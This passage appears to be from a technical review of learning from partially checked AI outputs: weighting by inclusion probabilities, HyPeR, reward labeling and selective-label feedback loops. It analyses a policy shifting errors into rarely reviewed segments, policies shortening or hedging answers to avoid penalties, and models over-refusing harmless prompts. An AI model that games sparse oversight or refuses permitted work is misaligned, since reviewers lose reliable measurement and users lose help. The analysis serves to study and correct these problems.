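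The remaining experiments trained policies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On UltraFeedback, again with 10% of AI labels flipped, ABC-Align's policy ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly with 5% human labels and 75% with 30%. PP-SSL's policy reached 69% and 72%, and a policy trained on human labels alone reached 64% and 68%. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. This was tested on school maths problems, where the trusted rewards came from a program that checked the answers, not from human judgement. ABC-Align's policy solved 72.1% of the problems with trusted rewards on 5% of the prompts and 75.2% with 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points more than PP-SSL's.

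### Leaving out the inclusion probabilities

In all of these training experiments, the examples that kept their trusted labels were chosen at random. Frankel and colleagues shuffled each preference dataset before splitting it, and Zhu and colleagues state that their basic loss is appropriate only when labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same distribution. Song and colleagues likewise note that the correction in prediction-powered inference cannot remove the judge's bias unless the labelled errors are representative.

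Applying these formulas to risk-selected labels replaces the weighted correction with a plain average over the checked segments. In the running example, this measures the judge mainly on the high-risk tenth of the output. The table shows the average result for three judges. The true error rate is 4.8%, and weighting by the recorded inclusion probabilities would recover it in every row.

| Judge | Error rate from AI labels | Unweighted correction | Corrected error rate |
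|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half the errors in each group | 2.4% | +12.2 points | 14.6% |
| Misses only the 18 low-risk errors | 3.0% | +0.4 points | 3.4% |
| Catches every error but wrongly flags 88 low-risk segments | 13.6% | −2.0 points | 11.6% |

For the judge in the top row, the correction does more harm than the judge's own mistakes. This judge misses 15 errors per 100 high-risk segments but only one per 100 low-risk segments, and four fifths of the checks are on high-risk segments. The other two judges make all their mistakes on low-risk segments, so the correction barely accounts for those mistakes.

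Giving the reward model the risk group as an input does not solve this. With an unweighted correction, its training target in each group is

AI rate + (group's share of the labels / group's share of the population) × (true rate − AI rate)

High-risk segments supply 80% of the labels but make up 10% of the population, so the loss multiplies the correction by eight. For the judge that misses half the errors, the target is 15% + 8 × 15% = 135%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training pushes the model towards predicting a 100% chance of error for every high-risk segment. In the low-risk group, the multiplier is 0.22, and the target is 1.2% instead of 2%. A correctly specified model doesn't need weights in ordinary training, but here it does unless the judge is also right.

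ABC-Align would have a further problem because it uses the checked segments to set how much weight the judge gets. The same judge's error averages 12.2 points on those segments, five times the true average of 2.4. The method would therefore give too much weight to unrepresentative human labels.

A team can fix the correction by dividing each difference by the recorded probability that its segment was selected for human labeling, or by estimating the correction only from spot-checks drawn at random from all segments. Zhu and colleagues give a weighted loss for mismatched data, but their printed formula divides by a ratio where their proof multiplies by it. They did not test this loss, and they leave practical algorithms for this case to future work.

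Overlap still matters, but a lack of it biases the estimate less than it does with weights alone. If reviewers read only the 100 high-risk segments, adding a judge that catches nine of the 18 low-risk errors raises the estimated error rate from 3.0% to 3.9%, because the judge also labels the segments that nobody checked. However, nobody could tell from the data that the judge had missed the other nine errors.

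When the team weights the human labels using the recorded probabilities, the skewed sample strengthens the case for accepting some bias because it makes those labels noisier. In the example with a single predicted error rate and a judge that catches half the errors, the best value of a is about 0.7 for 100 random checks and about 0.6 for the 80/20 split. With the 80/20 split, the team would therefore depend more on the judge but have only 20 ordinary segments on which to measure its bias.

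## What the policy learns when only some segments are rewarded

A developer might use the reviewers' verdicts directly as rewards for the policy and give the 900 unchecked segments in the running example a reward of zero. The same shortcut distorted the error rates that a reward model learned, and here it changes how much each error lowers the policy's reward.

### The price of an error

Suppose a segment earns −1 if a reviewer marks it as wrong and zero otherwise. The expected penalty for an error then equals its inclusion probability, which is 0.8 for a high-risk error and about 0.022 for a low-risk one. The total expected penalty for the policy's 48 errors is 24.4.

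Suppose training changes the policy so that it makes one fewer high-risk error and ten more low-risk errors. The output contains nine more errors, but the expected reward rises by 0.8 − 10 × 0.022 = 0.58. The expected reward would still rise if the policy added 35 low-risk errors for each high-risk error it removed.

The policy can therefore get more reward by making fewer errors or by making them in segments that reviewers check less often. If all 48 errors were in low-risk segments, the expected penalty would fall from 24.4 to 1.1 with no improvement in accuracy. Reinforcement learning can produce this shift even if the policy has no information about the checks, because it strengthens whatever behavior happened to get more reward.

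The result also depends on whether correct segments earn credit. The table compares penalties alone with a scheme that adds +1 for each segment a reviewer marks as correct.

| Average reward per segment | High-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only, every segment checked | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Penalties only, unchecked segments get zero | −0.24 | −0.0004 |
| Credit and penalties, every segment checked | +0.40 | +0.96 |
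| Credit and penalties, unchecked segments get zero | +0.32 | +0.02 |

With penalties alone, no segment can raise the total reward, so a policy that controls the length of its output does best by writing less. Credit removes that incentive but encourages the policy to write high-risk segments, the kind most often wrong. If reviewers checked everything, a low-risk segment would get more than twice as much reward as a high-risk one. When unchecked segments get zero, the high-risk segment gets 15 times as much as the low-risk one. Trading one high-risk error for ten low-risk ones still raises the total, because credit doubles both the reward gained by avoiding the first and the reward lost by making the others.

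### Dividing the reward by the inclusion probability

Importance weights correct these prices. Let r(y) be the true reward for segment y, and let g(y) be the gradient of the logarithm of the policy's probability of writing y. Moving the parameters along g(y) makes the segment more likely. Policy-gradient methods move them along

average of r(y) × g(y)

over segments that the policy writes. When reviewers check only some segments, the developer can replace r(y) with (S/π) × r(y), where S and π have the same meaning as in the weighted loss. Because S averages π, the weights cancel again:

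average of (S/π) × r(y) × g(y) = average of (π/π) × r(y) × g(y) = average of r(y) × g(y)

As before, the inclusion probability may depend on information that the policy never sees, but it must be above zero wherever the reward is not zero. A reviewer finds a low-risk error once in 45 times, and the penalty is now 45 when that happens. The average penalty is therefore 1, the same as for a high-risk error, so the policy no longer gains reward by shifting errors to rarely checked segments.

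The correction works for learning as well as estimation because the policy gradient is linear in the reward, so an unbiased reward gives an unbiased gradient. This is not guaranteed when training a reward model, because the labels determine the model's parameters. In a policy update, the current policy generates the segments before reviewers label them, so the labels cannot have influenced the parameters that produced the segments.

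This guarantee covers one update. If the developer reuses the same labels for many updates, the policy can overfit them. Some training methods also break the linearity. Standard GRPO, for example, divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation, so one reward of −45 would shrink the influence of every other answer in its group.

The price is variance. If g(y) has about the same size for every segment and the directions are unrelated, the variance of the gradient is roughly proportional to the sum of r²/π over all the segments:

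| Rewards | Every segment checked | 80/20 checks with weights |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | 1,000 | 40,625 |
| 0 if correct, −2 if wrong | 192 | 3,390 |

When the number of segments is fixed, both rows give the same average gradient, because g(y) averages zero and so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change that average. Subtracting 1 before weighting cuts the variance twelvefold, since the many correct low-risk segments then add no noise. But a single low-risk error would still dominate any update it appeared in.

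### HyPeR and rewards that are always visible

Predicted rewards can lower this variance, as predicted labels did for the reward model. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) studies recommendation systems, where a shop always sees clicks but only sometimes learns whether a customer bought or liked the product. The paper calls the rare signal the target reward and the plentiful ones secondary rewards. In risk-based checking, an AI judge's verdict could be a secondary reward.

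Their data come from an older policy, so each record needs a second weight, w, which is the current policy's probability of the action divided by the older policy's. Let x be the context (here, the prompt), a the action (the text written), and o an indicator that is 1 if the target reward r is visible. The simplest estimator, r-IPS, uses both weights:

r-IPS = (1/n) × Σ (o / p(o|x)) × w × r × g

The second, r-DR, adds a predicted reward q(x,a). Writing avg[ ] for an average over the actions that the current policy might take,

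r-DR = (1/n) × Σ (o / p(o|x)) × { w × (r − q(x,a)) × g + avg[q(x,a) × g] }

Both discard every record without a visible target reward. HyPeR uses all the records, together with a second prediction, q(x,a,s), that also takes the secondary rewards s into account:

target gradient = (1/n) × Σ { avg[q(x,a) × g] + w × (q(x,a,s) − q(x,a)) × g + (o / p(o|x)) × w × (r − q(x,a,s)) × g }

HyPeR = (1 − γ) × target gradient + γ × gradient of the secondary rewards

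The first term of the target gradient uses the basic prediction. The second term updates that prediction with the secondary rewards, and the third corrects the remaining error with the visible target rewards. Takehi and colleagues prove that the target gradient is unbiased if the older policy gave every action a nonzero probability, and that it has lower variance than r-DR if the secondary rewards make the prediction more accurate.

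The developer's goal may include the secondary rewards, with a weight β. Setting γ equal to β keeps HyPeR unbiased, while a larger γ adds some bias but reduces noise, a trade-off similar to ABC-Align's. To choose γ, the team tests each value on held-out records. It first resamples the training records up to their original number, because a smaller training set would exaggerate the noise and favour too large a γ.

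In simulations with 2,000 records, HyPeR with γ = β achieved the best combined reward whether target rewards were rare or common. When they were rare, it also achieved more target reward than the version with γ = 0, which optimizes only target reward. HyPeR also clearly outperformed the other methods on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users watched all 3,317 videos, so the true reward of every recommendation is known. Part of its lead over r-DR may arise because r-DR does not use predictions for records without a visible reward, and a version that used them would have been a stronger baseline.

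These results do not transfer directly to risk-based checking. Takehi and colleagues let the chance of seeing a reward depend only on the context, and by default their experiments gave every context the same chance, whereas a risk score depends on the output. If one prompt produced all 1,000 segments in the running example, p(o|x) would be 0.1 and every label would get a weight of 10. The average penalty would then be 0.8 × 10 = 8 for a high-risk error and 0.22 for a low-risk error, so low-risk errors would be as under-penalized relative to high-risk ones as before. Replacing p(o|x) with each segment's recorded inclusion probability restores the guarantee.

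The problem is much harder without recorded probabilities. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) studies rewards whose chance of being seen depends on the reward itself. Its test on patient data hides poor outcomes more often than good ones, to reflect the possibility that hospitals order fewer laboratory tests for deteriorating patients. Risk-based checking has the opposite bias, since errors are more likely to be checked than correct segments.

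### Which rewards to reveal

Other researchers keep unrevealed rewards at zero and study which rewards are most worth revealing. Chaudhari and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds where the researchers could reveal the reward in only some states, such as squares of a grid. No rule for choosing those states was best in every world.

In CliffWalk, where falling off a cliff carries a large penalty, revealing the rewards of half the states at random gave an average return of −1,236. Choosing states that the current policy often visits gave −87, close to the best possible return of about −75. This is likely because unrevealed rewards are set to zero, so the policy has no reason to avoid an unlabelled cliff. Once the policy starts walking into the cliff, a rule that selects often-visited states soon reveals the penalty. But in a world of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, random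 selection scored 0.7 out of 1 with half the states revealed, while every rule based on visits scored 0.2, probably because the older policy's data rarely included the passage.

The best sets of states included hazards even when the budget was small, which supports checking risky segments early. They also included states along the most rewarding paths and states from which an agent could recover after a mistake, and a risk score is not designed to identify either.

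In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) train a reward model on the revealed rewards and use it to estimate the missing ones, rather than setting them to zero. They subtract a margin from each estimate that grows with the model's uncertainty. An unchecked state therefore gets a low reward unless similar checked states had high rewards.

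They prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Part of this limit depends only on the available data, and the rest depends on the reward model's uncertainty in the states the best policy would visit, so uncertainty elsewhere does little harm. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, scores each candidate state for labeling by multiplying how easily the current policy can get from it to states that currently look valuable by how uncertain the reward model is about its reward. The table shows the share of states that needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the return it would earn with every reward revealed.

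| Task | SURE | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

SURE needed far fewer labels than either criterion alone. The reduction would probably be smaller for claims in a text, because the simulators' rewards contain no reviewer mistakes and neighbouring positions in a maze usually have similar rewards. Still, the result suggests that a team should check segments that a good policy would often write and that the reward model cannot yet score reliably, but many high-risk segments meet neither condition.

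A policy can get stuck when unobserved rewards are filled in with values that are too high. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin far away. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which lowers its reward. An agent that starts out expecting high rewards everywhere keeps collecting the nearby coin, because it never sees a reward that would correct its estimate. In their experiments, hiding nonzero rewards at random half the time was enough to make such agents settle on poor behaviour. Their solution regularly sends the agent to the state-action pairs it has visited least, regardless of the reward it expects there. A policy that writes text could get stuck in the same way if the reward model overrates a kind of segment that reviewers never check.

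### Refusing, shortening and hedging

Feedback concentrated on risky content can also teach habits that spread to ordinary content, and the clearest measurements of this concern refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed and trained it to refuse harmful requests. One training mix included about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general dataset. The other included only 248, made by removing the harmful part of each harmful request. The table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts after training on each mix.

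| Harmless prompts | Before training | Fine-tuning, general examples | Fine-tuning, matched examples | Reinforcement learning, general examples | Reinforcement learning, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| General chat | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench (resemble harmful requests) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |

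After fine-tuning with the general examples, the model refused almost all the school maths problems. Reinforcement learning didn't make it refuse maths problems, but still taught it to refuse two thirds of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Xue and colleagues attribute the refusals to harmless phrases in the harmful requests, such as "Can you help me". When they fine-tuned on harmful requests alone, the model refused every harmless rewrite of those requests, up from 3.6% before training. It refused looser paraphrases slightly less often.

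The matched examples worked better despite being far fewer, but they weakened the defence. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% with fine-tuning and from 8.2% to 25.3% with reinforcement learning. The team detected refusals by keywords, so these figures are approximate.

Risk-based checking automatically supplies matched examples. In the running example, reviewers check 80 high-risk segments, of which an average of 56 are correct and look much like the 24 that are wrong. Penalties alone still favour a correct risky claim over a wrong one, but the policy gains nothing by making a risky claim instead of leaving it out unless correct claims also earn credit.

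Policies do learn to leave claims out. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to avoid false statements. A long answer earned a reward of 1 if an AI judge found support for every claim in it and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for poor formatting and thin content. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen3-4B, on LongFact, a test of long factual answers.

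| Per answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Correct claims | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| False claims | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Training removed about four fifths of the false claims but also almost half of the correct ones. On FactScore, a harder test, the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. The judge examined every claim, so unchecked segments cannot explain the losses. The reward favoured short answers because each additional claim could lose the reward of 1 but not increase it, and the deduction for thin content was too small to prevent this.

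The second model also became more cautious before it became more accurate. On short trivia questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. The model's rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy improved mainly afterwards. A team that stops training early may therefore get most of the caution but little of the gain in accuracy.

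A policy can also keep a claim but make it too vague to be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, guards against this by counting phrases such as "red or orange" and multiplying the reward by

e^(−c × max(0, ambiguous phrases − free allowance))

The allowance grows with the length of the description, so the policy can express an occasional honest doubt without a penalty. With c = 0.5, two phrases beyond the allowance would cut the reward to 37% of its original value. A similar penalty could discourage hedging in reports, but it would need to exempt claims that really are uncertain.

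### Repeated rounds of checking

So far the selection rule has stayed fixed. In practice, a team would retrain the risk score on new labels and use it to choose what to label next. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes such a loop, in which a team fits a model, uses it to sort new cases, and adds labels only for the cases the model puts in one category. The model therefore affects which data it is later trained on.

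This can go wrong quickly. In the running example, suppose the team divides its 100 checks between the risk groups in proportion to the errors each group produced in the previous round. The table gives the average number of low-risk checks if the policy stays the same.

| Round | Using errors found | Using weighted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 37.5 |

Without weights, the 0.4 low-risk errors found in the first round give that group 1.6 checks in the second. Those checks find even fewer errors, and by the third round the group gets almost no checks, although it still contains 18 errors. Weighting the errors recovers the true counts of 30 high-risk and 18 low-risk errors on average, so the average split of checks stays the same from the second round on. Individual rounds would still vary a great deal, and if one found no low-risk errors, the group would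 get no checks in the next unless the team set a minimum.

The policy changes too. Suppose training halves the high-risk errors to 15 and doubles the low-risk errors to 36, so the total rises from 48 to 51. With the second-round checks from the unweighted column, reviewers would expect to find 14.8 errors instead of the 24.4 they found before, so the team would see a 39% improvement even though the output got slightly worse.

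Lending has a similar loop, except that lenders learn the outcome only for applicants who look safe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on such labels can end at the model farthest from the one that full information would give, even if the applicants never change. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, but the model's single parameter controls only how much more likely one group is predicted to repay than the other. With all the labels, the best setting treats the groups alike, but the lender sees only the favoured group's repayments, so retraining pushes the parameter to its limit. The example depends on a misspecified model and a strict cut-off.

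Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending in which each decision changed applicants' credit scores. Adding data from earlier rounds barely helped, because those rounds also lacked labels for rejected applicants. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because the cut-off gave rejected applicants no chance of a label. Their own method uses similar accepted applicants to set a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repayment, then trains for the worst case within that range. It came closest to the model trained on all the labels. But it depends on how sharply repayment can differ between similar applicants, which can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated this from a small group accepted at random.

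Fraud detection can fail in the opposite direction. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a company never learns whether a transaction it blocked as fraud was legitimate. If it records every blocked transaction as fraud, the next model trains on false alarms labeled as fraud. A team that automatically deleted high-risk segments and recorded them as errors would have the same problem.

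The closest parallel to risk-based checking is insurers investigating the most suspicious claims. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) compare two rules for choosing which claims to investigate. Under the first, the insurer always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Under the second, it draws claims at random in proportion to that chance. In their simulations, the model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud under the first rule, however many claims the insurer investigated, but appeared to learn it under the second. They assumed a well-specified model, so they did not need importance weights, which is consistent with Shimodaira's result. Their general condition for successful learning is a conjecture, so the evidence for the randomised rule comes from the simulations.

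*FAA Framework* (2025) reports that banks' alert systems for credit card fraud routinely send some transactions to reviewers regardless of risk score, to find kinds of fraud that the current model misses. But random checks alone make a poor training set when errors are rare. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of tax audits in the United States, found that a model trained only on random audits chose cases to audit less well and less consistently than one that also learned from audits selected by risk. For a team that checks AI outputs, these findings favour keeping some random checks in every round and training on labels from both random and risk-based checks. Labels from earlier rounds then need the inclusion probabilities of their own round and, for policy training, the ratio w that r-IPS uses to account for changes in the policy.
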